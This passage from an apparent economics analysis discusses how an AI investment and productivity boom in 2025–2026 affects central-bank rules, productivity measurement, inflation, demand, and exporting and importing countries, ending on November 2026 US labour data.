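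Under the Taylor rule, the growing error in the estimated output gap pushes the policy rate up by half a point a year, as in the earlier example of an unnoticed surge. In the first year the underestimate of r* cancels this error, so the rate is right by accident. After four years the rule's real policy rate is 1.5 points too high when inflation is on target. That rate would be right only if inflation had fallen to minus 1 percent.

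The change-based rule keeps lowering the policy rate as long as inflation is below 2 percent and unemployment is steady, so inflation can settle only at 2 percent. Under the nominal GDP rule, real growth accounts for 3 of the 4 percentage points, so inflation is 1 percent.

In the opposite mistake, the bank becomes convinced that AI has raised trend growth to 3 percent and r* to 1.5 percent when neither has changed. The table shows the inflation rate at which each rule would keep output at potential, though actual inflation would take time to reach that rate.

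| Rule | Unseen surge | False alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor rule after two years | 1% | 3% |
| Taylor rule after four years | −1% | 5% |
| Change-based rule | 2% | 2% |
| Nominal GDP rule | 1% | 2% |

If the bank believed in the surge strongly enough to raise its nominal GDP target to 5 percent, and the surge did not happen, the result would be inflation of 3 percent. That error is limited, whereas under the Taylor rule the error grows every year until the bank changes its mind about the surge.

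A real central bank would probably change its mind. Yellen objected that tests like these compare the new rule with officials who don't adjust as inflation moves away from target, whereas the FOMC constantly revises its estimates of r* and the NAIRU. The table is a better guide to what happens if other shocks, such as oil prices and tariffs, make the error hard to detect.

The change-based rule looks best in the table only because unemployment is steady in both cases. Suppose instead that AI displaces enough workers to raise unemployment by one point in a year, while AI investment keeps total spending growing at 4 percent. The nominal GDP rule leaves the policy rate unchanged. The change-based rule cuts it by 6 points, or to zero if the rate starts below 6 percent, even though the NAIRU has risen and demand is not weak. If inflation then rose to one point above target and unemployment held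 steady, the rule would take more than four years to reverse the full cut.

A bank could avoid this by responding to output growth instead of unemployment, as in the rule that Gavin and colleagues tested. With the numbers above, inflation under that rule would settle at 1 percent after an undetected surge, the same as under the nominal GDP rule, and the bank would not cut its policy rate just because AI had put people out of work.

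## Productivity statistics: can a surge be seen while it happens?

American labour productivity has grown more than twice as fast since 2023 as it did in the 2010s. If that is the new trend, a central bank that still uses the old one in a Taylor rule will eventually set its rate too high. But productivity growth varies widely from quarter to quarter, and statisticians revise the figures for years, so three and a half years of strong growth is too short a period to establish whether the trend has changed. And most of the pickup so far has come from more equipment and more intensive work, not from better technology.

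### The latest figures

The Chicago Fed puts productivity growth at 2.5 percent a year for 2023 to 2026, against 1.1 percent for 2011 to 2019. Growth in the 2010s was unusually weak, so this comparison makes the recent rate look more exceptional than it is. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, roughly a return to the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

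In its newest release, dated December 8, 2026, the bureau estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. A month earlier it had estimated 3.6 percent. Output grew 4.9 percent while hours worked didn't change. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, notes that an earlier revision to GDP growth, from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, had pointed to the change. The estimate of productivity growth over the year is now 2.4 percent, up from 2.1.

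Revisions of this size are common. The table shows annual rates. The early figure for late 2025 comes from Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* and the later one from Musalem.

| Quarter | Early estimate | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

Statistical agencies also revise older data. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, and its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) find that revisions typically come several years after the first figures and have made the American productivity trend harder to judge. The Fed faced this problem in the 1990s, when revised figures turned an apparent stall in 1996 into an acceleration.

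Even without revisions, different measures of productivity growth can give conflicting signals. According to Fleming's *Q1 2026*, productivity grew at an annualized rate of only 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 but was 2.9 percent higher than a year before. By the third quarter, the annualized quarterly rate had risen to 4.9 percent, while growth over the year had fallen to 2.4 percent.

Productivity growth also differs widely across sectors. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations and fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing. If nonfinancial corporations produce about two-thirds of nonfarm output, productivity in the other third, which includes banks and unincorporated businesses, must have fallen by nearly 3 percent. In 1996 a similar gap made FOMC members suspect that the official totals were too low. Such a gap could equally mean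 that the corporate figure is too high.

### How long it takes to see one extra point

A simple calculation shows how much the noise matters. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of s percentage points, the average over n quarters has a standard error of:

standard error = s / √n

By the usual convention, a rise in average growth counts as evidence of a new trend if it is at least two standard errors. The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of growth in percentage points and n is the number of observations. To detect a rise of one percentage point, the central bank therefore needs 2s/√n to be at most 1, so n must be at least 4s².

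| Quarterly volatility (s) | Quarters needed | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 points | 64 | 16 |
| 3 points | 36 | 9 |
| 2 points | 16 | 4 |

*Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, a 2006 New York Fed paper by James Kahn and Robert Rich, puts the standard deviation of quarterly productivity growth since 1947 at nearly 4 percentage points. Kahn and Rich found that growth was above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters. Growth has looked calmer recently, with a standard deviation of a little under 2 points over the last four quarters, but that is a very small sample.

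The calculation understates the central bank's difficulty because it assumes that the bank knows the old trend exactly and that each quarter's noise is independent. In practice, a strong economy can raise productivity for several quarters in a row. Even after 16 years, a bank facing a volatility of 4 points would detect a true one-point rise only half the time, because the noise is as likely to pull the average below the new trend as above it.

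### Reading pay and consumption alongside productivity

Kahn and Rich wanted to recognise a change in trend sooner. *Tracking the new economy*, an earlier paper on their method, found that productivity data alone were not enough, so they added other series that should share the same trend. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect output per hour, real pay per hour, real consumption per hour worked, and hours worked. In the long run the first three should grow at the same rate, because better technology is what allows people to earn and consume more for each hour of work.
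2. Split each series into a shared trend, a shared business cycle and noise of its own. Hours worked help to identify the cycle but have no part in the trend.
3. Let the trend grow at one of two speeds, and estimate both speeds from the data. Kahn and Rich got 2.9 percent a year for high growth and 1.3 percent for low growth.
4. After each quarter, update the probability that the economy is in the high-growth regime.

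The second step is this equation, for series i:

Qᵢ = γᵢX + λᵢx + zᵢ

X is the trend, x is the cycle and z is the noise. γ (gamma) is the same for productivity, pay and consumption, and it is zero for hours.

The last step works like a doctor revising a diagnosis as test results come in. Stripped down to productivity alone, with a volatility of s, it is:

new odds = old odds × exp[1.6 × (growth − 2.1) / s²]

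The 1.6 is the difference between the two growth rates, and 2.1 is their midpoint. A quarter with growth of 2.1 percent leaves the odds of the fast-growth regime unchanged, and faster growth raises them. The full model uses all four series and allows for a small chance that the regime has just switched.

Kahn and Rich tested the model on the data available in each past year. Productivity had shifted to high growth in 1997. The model's estimated probability of a high-growth period rose clearly in the 1998 data, and by 1999 it was about as high as in estimates made with later data. A two-year delay is short by the standard of the table above, but the model would not have helped in 1996.

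Data revisions can also make the model give wrong signals. In 2005 it began to signal a return to low growth because pay had slowed. Revised figures then showed faster pay growth, and in late 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that productivity was still on its high-growth path. But the original warning was right. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which uses the same model, dates the return to low growth to around 2005. It also mentions several false alarms, mostly around turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession.

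### Growth of 2.5 percent and a one-in-four chance

Until August 2024 the model still pointed to low growth, despite a strong 2023. By late 2024 it put the probability of high growth at 41 percent, mostly because a revision to the national accounts had raised measured productivity growth since 2019 by about 0.2 percentage points a year, and growth in pay and consumption by more.

Using the same approach, St. Louis Fed staff put the probability of high growth at only 25 percent for the first quarter of 2026, even though average growth of 2.5 percent was closer to the high-growth rate than to the low one. The estimate was low partly because growth had just slowed to 1.6 percent and then 0.8 percent, and partly because productivity data are noisy. The amount of noise assumed makes a large difference. If the probability of high growth was 15 percent at the start of 2023 and growth then averaged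 2.5 percent for thirteen quarters, the formula raises the probability to only about 23 percent with a volatility of 4 points, but to about 59 percent with a volatility of 2 points.

The choice of productivity series matters just as much. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) ran a similar model on data through 2025. The model put the probability of high growth at 57 percent using labour productivity and 21 percent using TFP.

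The formula also gives a rough update of the St. Louis estimate, which was a probability of 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. Growth in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent, exactly the midpoint, so it leaves the probability unchanged. Third-quarter growth of 4.9 percent raises the probability to about 31 percent if volatility is 4 points and about 50 percent if it is 2 points. With the November estimate of 3.6 percent for third-quarter growth, the probability at 2 points of volatility would have been only 38 percent.

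The full model would probably give a lower number, because real hourly pay rose just 0.7 percent over the year, slower than even the low-growth trend. But AI could make pay a misleading signal. The method relies on pay keeping up with productivity in the long run, and workers' share of output has fallen to 52.7 percent, the lowest on record. If AI is moving income from workers to owners, pay could grow slowly during a productivity surge, and the model could miss the surge. Consumption could mislead in the other direction. If households spend ahead of expected gains, consumption per hour rises before productivity does, and the model would count that rise as evidence of a surge.

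If the probability of the high-growth regime is between 31 and 50 percent, the best estimate of trend growth is between 1.8 and 2.1 percent a year. A central bank that used 2.5 percent would be acting as if that probability were 75 percent.

### More equipment, harder work or better technology

Some growth in labour productivity comes from extra equipment, a more skilled workforce or more intensive use of staff and machines. The rest is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) uses business-sector data to compare the recent productivity pickup with the computer boom.

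| Growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour productivity | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP | 2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Labour productivity growth is one percentage point higher than in 2005–2022, but total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of the increase. Investment and more intensive use of resources contributed 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, nearly double their earlier contribution.

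The latest TFP figures are weaker still. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP grew 1.1 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but it fell 0.4 percent once adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. More intensive use can raise output only so far, since a factory can add a night shift only once. The adjusted series is a volatile estimate, but it does not support the idea that better technology explains the growth of early 2026.

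The source of productivity growth matters for interest rates. Investment in data centres and software uses up savings, whereas better technology raises output without doing so. Productivity growth from this investment lasts only while firms keep adding data centres and software, and their spending raises demand in the meantime.

The 1990s are a reason not to dismiss the surge on these grounds, since labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP from about mid-1996. When the San Francisco Fed's economists ran their model on data ending in 1997, both probabilities were rising and labour productivity gave the more optimistic estimate, much as now. They used revised data, so the signal was less clear at the time. One earlier episode is also weak evidence, because firms can invest heavily in a technology that disappoints.

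### Whether AI caused the pickup

Productivity growth picked up soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, probably too soon for AI to have caused it. Growth averaged 3.6 percent in the last three quarters of 2023, when few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Fed conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably reflects earlier causes.

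Many things besides AI could have raised productivity growth. Supply chains recovered from the pandemic, so workers spent less time waiting for parts. More people changed jobs and started businesses, and some ended up in work that suited them better. Remote work may have made some firms more efficient. Musalem puts most weight on non-AI automation that firms bought when labour became expensive. Most of these are one-time gains, so the longer fast growth continues, the less of it they can explain.

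Evidence by industry is mixed. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, saw a large contribution from AI to productivity growth because output in information and communication technology was rising while employment there fell (Fortune, 2026). Li compared how much the industries that use AI most add to productivity growth now with how much they added before the pandemic. The contribution rose in professional services but not in information, finance or education.

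A comparison with Canada also suggests caution about crediting AI tools with the American pickup in productivity. Canadian firms can use the same AI models as American ones, and they are adopting them and investing more in technology. Yet in August 2026 Capital Economics found little sign that AI was raising productivity there. *AI Paradox* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, describes productivity growth across advanced economies as subdued. If AI tools alone had caused the American pickup, other countries should be seeing some of it. But those countries might be slower to adopt AI, and they have had less of the data-centre boom, which raises American productivity by giving workers more equipment.

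### Why gains at work may not show up in the totals

The Bank of Canada paper reports that studies designed to isolate AI's effect on particular workers or firms find productivity gains of 15 to 60 percent. St. Louis Fed economists, whom Musalem cites, find that productivity has risen in occupations where AI use has become more common. This evidence is weaker, because productivity in the occupations that adopted AI early may have been rising anyway.

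Large productivity gains on some tasks can add little to total output. If AI raises output by 30 percent on tasks that take up 10 percent of working time, in firms that employ 20 percent of workers, total output rises by 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.6 percent. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, which would be too small to distinguish from noise in the data. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. But the total effect could grow quickly. If AI came to help with 30 percent of working time in firms with 60 percent of workers, the same gain per task would raise output by 5.4 percent, or about 1.8 points a year over three years.

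Adopting a new technology also takes work whose value the statistics don't count. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting dip and rebound in measured productivity the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm with 100 employees might make 100 units a day, then assign 10 employees to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units with the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent, even though the redesign is a valuable investment. When the redesign is finished, all 100 employees work in production again and make 115 units a day. Measured productivity has jumped 28 percent from its low point, but the firm is only 15 percent more productive than when it started. A central bank that mistook the rebound for the new trend would overestimate future productivity growth.

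World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* reports evidence of this pattern in manufacturing, where firms that adopt new technology tend to lose productivity at first and gain more later. The gains from electricity took decades to arrive because factories first had to change their layouts.

Brynjolfsson thinks the dip is over and the United States is entering a "harvest phase". In February 2026 he estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, Fortune reported, though he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later put the increase at 2.2 percent, and adjusted TFP then fell in the first half of 2026. These results are weaker than a harvest phase should produce. The J-curve is hard to use as a guide to policy because weak TFP is consistent both with a surge that is still coming and with no surge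 at all.

Shifts of workers between industries can slow growth in total output even after AI raises productivity in some of them. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half making software and half caring for the elderly, and people always want equal amounts of both. If AI doubles what each software worker can make, workers move into care until the amounts match again, and total output rises by 33 percent. A second doubling adds only 20 percent and a third 11 percent, because each time fewer people work in the industry that is improving. If people were happy to replace care with software, workers would move the other way and total output would grow faster.

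Finally, statisticians may miss improvements in quality. If AI helps a doctor reach the right diagnosis on the first visit, the patient is better off, but the clinic records fewer appointments. The Cleveland Fed points out that such an error would hide a change in trend only if it grew, since an error of constant size would affect the years before and after equally, but AI might well make it grow.

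### Signs that could come sooner

John Williams, the New York Fed's president, has called spotting a productivity surge in real time "extraordinarily difficult", according to Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026). A central bank can avoid some of the problem by using interest-rate rules that don't require an estimate of the productivity trend, and it can also look beyond the headline productivity figure.

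The most useful evidence of a surge would be a sustained rise in TFP adjusted for intensive use, since a burst of investment or an added night shift should not produce one. A few quarters of such a rise would be stronger evidence than another quarter like the last one. If AI is the cause, growth should also become concentrated in the industries that use it most, which Li did not find in the data through 2025.

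Company reports arrive faster than either. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. But executives have an incentive to tell investors that an expensive technology is paying off, so these remarks are better evidence of AI adoption than of productivity gains.

Profits are harder to exaggerate. Greenspan used them in 1996 to infer that productivity was growing faster than reported. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, unit labour cost in nonfinancial corporations fell 0.8 percent and profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent. Both changes are consistent with a real gain in productivity. But profits also rise when strong demand lets firms charge more, and inflation is well above target in 2026, unlike in 1996.

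## Price, investment and financial data: what the AI boom does to demand

AI's effect on American spending is easier to see than its effect on productivity. Technology firms are building data centres very quickly, and households that own shares have become richer and are spending some of the gain. AI has also raised some prices in 2026, though nobody has separated its contribution to inflation from those of oil and tariffs. These effects favour higher interest rates for now, but a collapse in AI investment would remove much of the case for them.

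### How much AI investment adds to growth

*How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich 2026, Minneapolis Fed) reports that capital spending by the five largest investors in AI data centres was $200 billion in 2024 and may approach $1 trillion by 2027. Private investment in the United States totals about $5.5 trillion a year. *In Our Time*, a speech Warsh gave in August 2026, put growth in equipment and intangible investment at around 9 percent over the year, the fastest since 2021. Warsh thought AI probably accounted for more than half of this year's growth in capital spending.

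Much of this money goes abroad. Suppose a firm spends $100 on servers, of which $70 pays for imported chips and parts. Investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $70 of imports, so GDP rises by only $30.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, made this subtraction for the whole American economy. They added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. The table gives their results in percentage points of annualised growth, as Axios reported them in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

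| Quarter | AI-related spending | Net imports | Net contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

These estimates are rough, because the categories include ordinary office computers and software that has nothing to do with AI.

Imports also help explain why economists disagree so widely about how much AI investment added to growth in 2025. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that investment in software and information processing equipment made up 92 percent of growth in the first half of that year. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put the contribution of AI investment over the whole year at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year*. Shares of growth are also misleading when growth is weak. GDP grew only about 0.2 percent in the fourth quarter of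 2025, so a contribution of 0.14 points accounted for most of that growth.

The estimates for 2026 are closer together. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* attributes 44 percent of growth over the year to the second quarter to computers and software, or 36 percent after subtracting net imports. Torsten Slok of Apollo, an investment firm, estimated in November that AI investment had provided roughly 65 percent of growth over three quarters, but he did not subtract imported equipment. About a third is the most defensible figure for the effect on American output. The price of memory chips, however, depends on firms' total spending, including spending on imports.

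Demand then picked up in the third quarter. Private domestic demand, which excludes trade, inventories and government spending, grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent, faster than GDP's 4.3 percent (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Part of the upward revision to GDP growth came from new price data for software (IANS, 2026, *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc*). Statisticians now estimate that the same dollars bought more software than they first thought, so the revision overstates the change in what firms spent.

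### Why housing gives way first

In August, Alisdair McKay, an adviser at the Minneapolis Fed, pointed out that total private investment had stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. More money was going into data centres and less into housing, so demand for investment funds had not risen much. On this evidence, AI has probably raised r* by less than the headlines about data centres suggest.

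That offset looks weaker after the third quarter. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) reported first estimates showing that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent while housing investment fell at 3.3 percent. If business investment is about 14 percent of GDP and housing about 4 percent, business investment added 1.8 percentage points to growth and housing subtracted only 0.1.

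Higher interest rates restrain housing much more than data centres. Suppose a firm borrows to buy servers and repays the loan in equal instalments over five years. If the interest rate rises from 5.4 to 6.4 percent, its payments rise by only about 3 percent, because most of each instalment repays the amount borrowed. The same increase raises the payment on a thirty-year mortgage by about 11 percent. The higher rate will do little to deter a firm that expects large profits from AI, but it may stop a family from buying a house.

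Paul Donovan of UBS, a bank, therefore calls AI-related demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach". *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his view that the Fed could offset this demand only by causing near-recessionary conditions in the parts of the economy that do respond to interest rates. If total spending is too high, the central bank still has to reduce it, but most of the reduction will come from home buyers and small firms.

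### Paying for the boom with debt

AI firms have turned from using their own profits to borrowing. They raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, had about $200 billion of loans to AI-related firms in 2025, up from almost nothing in 2016.

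Borrowing makes these firms more dependent on lenders' confidence, even if a small change in interest rates matters little to them. The signals from lenders are mixed. Warsh noted in August that investors were demanding unusually little extra interest on corporate bonds overall. But the extra interest on the largest data-centre companies' debt was still high because they were issuing so much of it, according to the Federal Reserve minutes for September. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) observed that share prices had risen far above what debt markets implied.

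Private loans are also hard to monitor. Pablo Hernández de Cos, the head of the BIS, described much of the funding as "opaque and interconnected", according to The Star's *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* (2026). A central bank might therefore not learn how exposed lenders are until some borrowers have failed.

### Spending out of share gains

AI has probably raised household spending more through the stock market than through a general belief that everyone will be richer. McKay doubts that many people expect a richer economy to make them richer. But the S&P 500 share index rose 80 percent between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late July 2026. He assumes that shareholders spend about 3 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth, in which case the gains add between half a percent and 1 percent of GDP to consumption each year.

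Knightley's estimate is lower, at 0.44 percent of GDP. Household financial assets grew by $33 trillion over three and a half years, and he assumes people spent 1.5 cents of each dollar gained. He uses this smaller number because the richest fifth of households own most of the wealth and spend about 0.8 cents of each extra dollar, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else. Both economists count gains that would have happened without AI, so their figures are probably too high.

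Together, the wealth effect and the 0.7 points of net investment in early 2026 add between 1.1 and 1.7 percent of GDP a year to demand. If capacity did not grow and no other spending fell, the output gap would rise by the same amount and the Taylor rule would give a policy rate 0.6 to 0.9 points higher. These are upper estimates, because other spending did fall, especially on housing, and productivity has grown. McKay judges that whatever capacity AI has added, it "has brought a larger increase in demand".

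### Chips, electricity and building costs

The AI boom's clearest direct effect on prices comes through memory chips, because data centres and consumer devices use the same ones. Two South Korean companies make about 70 percent of the world's supply of the most common type. In June Apple raised the price of the iPad Air by 25 percent, and Nintendo is charging more for its Switch 2 console. Both companies blamed the cost of memory and storage.

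These goods are a small part of what people buy. If computers, phones and consoles make up 2 percent of household spending and AI raises their prices by 10 percent, inflation would be 0.2 percentage points higher for a year. Central banks usually look through such an increase, but McKay thinks this one could last longer than one caused by a tariff or an oil shock, because firms plan to keep building data centres for years.

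The evidence on electricity is thinner. Steel makers blame data centres for their higher power bills, but one industry's complaint is not an estimate of what households pay. If electricity is 1.5 percent of household spending and data centres raised its price by 10 percent, inflation would rise by 0.15 percentage points, plus the effect of any higher electricity costs that firms passed on to customers.

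Data centres also compete for steel and building workers. Electricians who can wire a server hall may be scarce, but Knightley finds that construction spending is growing only in data centres and power generation. Weak house building should free some workers and materials, which makes a general rise in construction pay less likely. Average hourly earnings across the economy rose only 3.1 percent over the year to August.

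There is little sign that AI has offset these increases by making anything cheaper for consumers. Software prices should be among the first to fall, since programmers use AI so heavily, but Horwich reports that they have been flat or rising since generative AI arrived, after falling for years. The official software category is a poor test, however, because until recently it included flash drives and other storage, whose prices had jumped. Fed economists estimated that storage may have caused about a quarter of the category's rise between November 2025 and March 2026.

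Cheaper AI tools would not directly lower consumer inflation much, because only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for them. Those households typically spend $20 to $30 a month, which averages at most about $11 a year across all households. Any large effect would have to come from AI lowering other firms' costs. European researchers, whose work Horwich cites, found lower inflation in sectors where more firms had adopted AI. The finding is encouraging, but firms in those sectors might have been cutting costs anyway.

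### What caused inflation in 2026

When Warsh spoke in August, PCE inflation was 3.7 percent. The latest figure, for October, is 3.8 percent, but in between the statisticians changed their method, which lowered measured inflation by about 0.2 points. On a consistent method, inflation therefore rose by more than 0.1 points. One of the changes took storage devices out of the software category, which removed part of AI's measured effect on prices.

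| Month of 2026 | Method | Total inflation | Core inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | Old | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| August | Old | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| August | New | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| September | New | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| October | New | 3.8% | 3.3% |

In September the Fed's staff attributed most of the rise in inflation over the past year to earlier tariff increases, higher energy and input costs from geopolitical conflict, and higher prices for technology goods because of the AI buildout. They did not say how much each had contributed.

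In October, inflation was 1.8 percentage points above the 2 percent target. Food and energy prices directly accounted for roughly 0.5 points of the excess, based on the gap between total and core inflation. The other 1.3 points were in core inflation, and oil accounted for some of that too, because airlines and delivery firms pass on their fuel costs.

More expensive devices can't explain most of the 1.3 points. If devices make up 2 percent of spending, their prices would have had to rise 65 percent to account for all of it. Pay is not an obvious cause either, since unit labour cost rose only a little over 2 percent over the year to the third quarter. The remaining candidates are tariffs, the indirect effects of energy prices, and demand strong enough for firms to raise prices faster than their labour costs rise. AI contributes to that demand, but so does everything else that people and firms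 buy, and a restaurant that raises its prices because it is busy can't tell how much of its business comes from customers who made money on Nvidia shares.

Price rises have also become more widespread. Warsh divided the PCE index into 199 components and found that 54 percent of them had risen more than 3 percent in a year, compared with 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic. In October several FOMC members reported that price pressure from the AI buildout was spreading beyond the industries that supply data centres. Heather Long, an economist quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026), said that "America's inflation problem is bigger than an energy shock". The breadth of the increases supports her view, although expensive oil could explain some of it because oil affects many firms' costs.

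The central bank may be able to look through inflation from tariffs and oil, but not the part that comes from AI investment and share wealth, because both add to demand. Nobody can measure that part directly, so growth in private demand is a better reason to raise rates than any estimate of it.

### What bond yields and r* can show

Yields on US government bonds of two to ten years rose by around 0.35 percentage points between the Fed's July and September meetings. At longer maturities most of the increase was in real yields, which is what an AI boom that raised r* should produce. But the Fed's market staff listed competition for funds from AI companies as only one of several explanations, along with expectations of a higher policy rate, signs of a strong economy, worsening conflict abroad and changes in how the Treasury bought back its debt.

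Heavy government borrowing can raise yields, just as borrowing by AI firms can. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell after AI model releases. This does not contradict the summer's increase, because they measured reactions to news about AI's abilities, while the summer's yields also reflected the money that firms had to raise.

Estimates of r* have the same difficulty, because economists infer r* from how the economy behaves at a given real policy rate. If spending stays strong after rates rise, the estimate goes up, whether the cause is data centres, wealth from shares or a government deficit. Cristina Arellano of the Minneapolis Fed gives a reason to expect AI to have a modest effect on r*. Technology is about 15 percent of American output but only 7 percent of consumption, and in standard models r* depends mainly on expected consumption growth.

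The Fed can still judge whether its current rate is loose or tight without isolating AI's effect on r*. It raised the policy rate by a quarter point in September, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. With inflation at 3.8 percent, the real policy rate is about 0.1 percent, while the New York Fed's estimates of r* are near 1 percent. Policy is therefore somewhat loose even if AI has not raised r*. On October 28, Warsh said that financial conditions had tightened but that he was "unwilling and unable to call them tight" (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

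### If AI investment collapses

AI-related shares fell in November and early December 2026. The right interest rate response depends on why they fell. On November 25 American shares dropped after the government reported fast growth and higher inflation, which made a rate increase more likely. Such a fall is part of how higher rates slow spending, so cutting rates in response would undo the effect. If shares fall because investors no longer expect AI to be profitable, demand is weakening for reasons other than interest rates, and the central bank has a reason to cut.

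Lower share prices would reduce consumption first. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* considers a scenario in which real household wealth does not grow in 2026, which might result from a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 between June and December. In that case, consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth about two-thirds of a point lower.

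Investment could then fall, because firms that rely on bonds and private credit can't keep building if lenders withdraw. The Fed's staff attributed all of this year's rise in share prices to higher actual and expected profits, but chipmakers' profits come from other companies' spending on data centres and would disappear if that spending stopped. Voters could also slow construction. Lichtenberg reports that measures restricting data centres passed in 44 places in the November elections.

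If AI investment falls by 2 percent of GDP and half of that spending was on imports, American output falls by 1 percent directly and by another 0.7 percent because shareholders lose wealth. The output gap therefore goes from zero to about −1.7 percent. The Taylor rule rates in the table are calculated with core inflation, on the assumption that the boom had raised r* from 1 to 1.5 percent.

| Case | r* | Core inflation | Output gap | Policy rate |
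| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boom continues | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Investment collapses, inflation stays high | 1 | 3.3 | −1.7 | 4.1 |
| Investment collapses, inflation falls | 1 | 2.5 | −1.7 | 2.9 |

The collapse lowers the right policy rate by 1.4 points even before inflation responds. The right rate is still slightly above the present one, because the Fed had not raised its rate as far as the boom required, so the Fed should stop raising rates rather than cut them. The case for cutting would be strong once core inflation fell, or sooner if defaults on AI debt made banks and funds stop lending to other borrowers.

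By early December there was little evidence of a collapse in spending. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October, and the saving rate rose from 3.6 to 4.1 percent. But one-time Medicare rebate payments had raised incomes that month, and people often save such payments at first. New orders for servers, and lenders' willingness to finance them, would be better evidence than another month of share prices.

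### Countries that sell AI equipment and countries that buy it

The AI boom affects South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore mainly by raising the price of what they export. If a Korean firm gets $150 for a chip that used to bring $100, the country produces no more than before but can buy 50 percent more imports with each chip. Real GDP misses this gain in income because it measures the volume of production. A central bank that watched only real GDP would underestimate how much households and firms could spend, and might set its rate too low.

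But the gain may not spread far. Five companies earned 43 percent of South Korea's export income in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 percent two years earlier. If they save the windfall or invest it abroad, consumer demand may hardly change. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that if the money goes into property and shares instead, it could feed an asset bubble, as earlier credit booms did while inflation was still low.

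Countries that import the equipment pay more for the same servers, which leaves them less income to spend on other things. Australia's investment in data centres has passed 1 percent of its GDP, but much of the extra demand goes to foreign chipmakers. Until the servers raise productivity, Australia faces higher equipment prices and only a modest increase in demand for its own workers, so it has less reason than South Korea to raise rates. The United States also imports most of its hardware, but its households own shares in the companies that are profiting, which adds demand that most other importers don't get.

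A collapse would reverse these positions. If an American firm cancelled the $100 server order in the earlier example, American output would fall by $30 and output in the supplying countries by $70. Chip prices would probably fall too, which would cut the exporters' income further but make equipment cheaper for the remaining buyers. The Bank of Korea might then need to cut its rate sooner and further than the Fed, even though the cancelled investment was in the United States.

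## Labour-market data: displacement or weak demand

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is too low to suggest either mass displacement or a general shortage of demand. Employers are hiring few people, but the workforce is also growing slowly, so unemployment has stayed low. The best evidence of displacement concerns workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs that AI can partly do, but something other than AI may explain it.

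### Few layoffs and little hiring

US payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell, from 4.1 to 4 percent. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes economists who disagreed about these figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called them "awesomely strong", reasoning that most people who want a job already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called them "shockingly weak".

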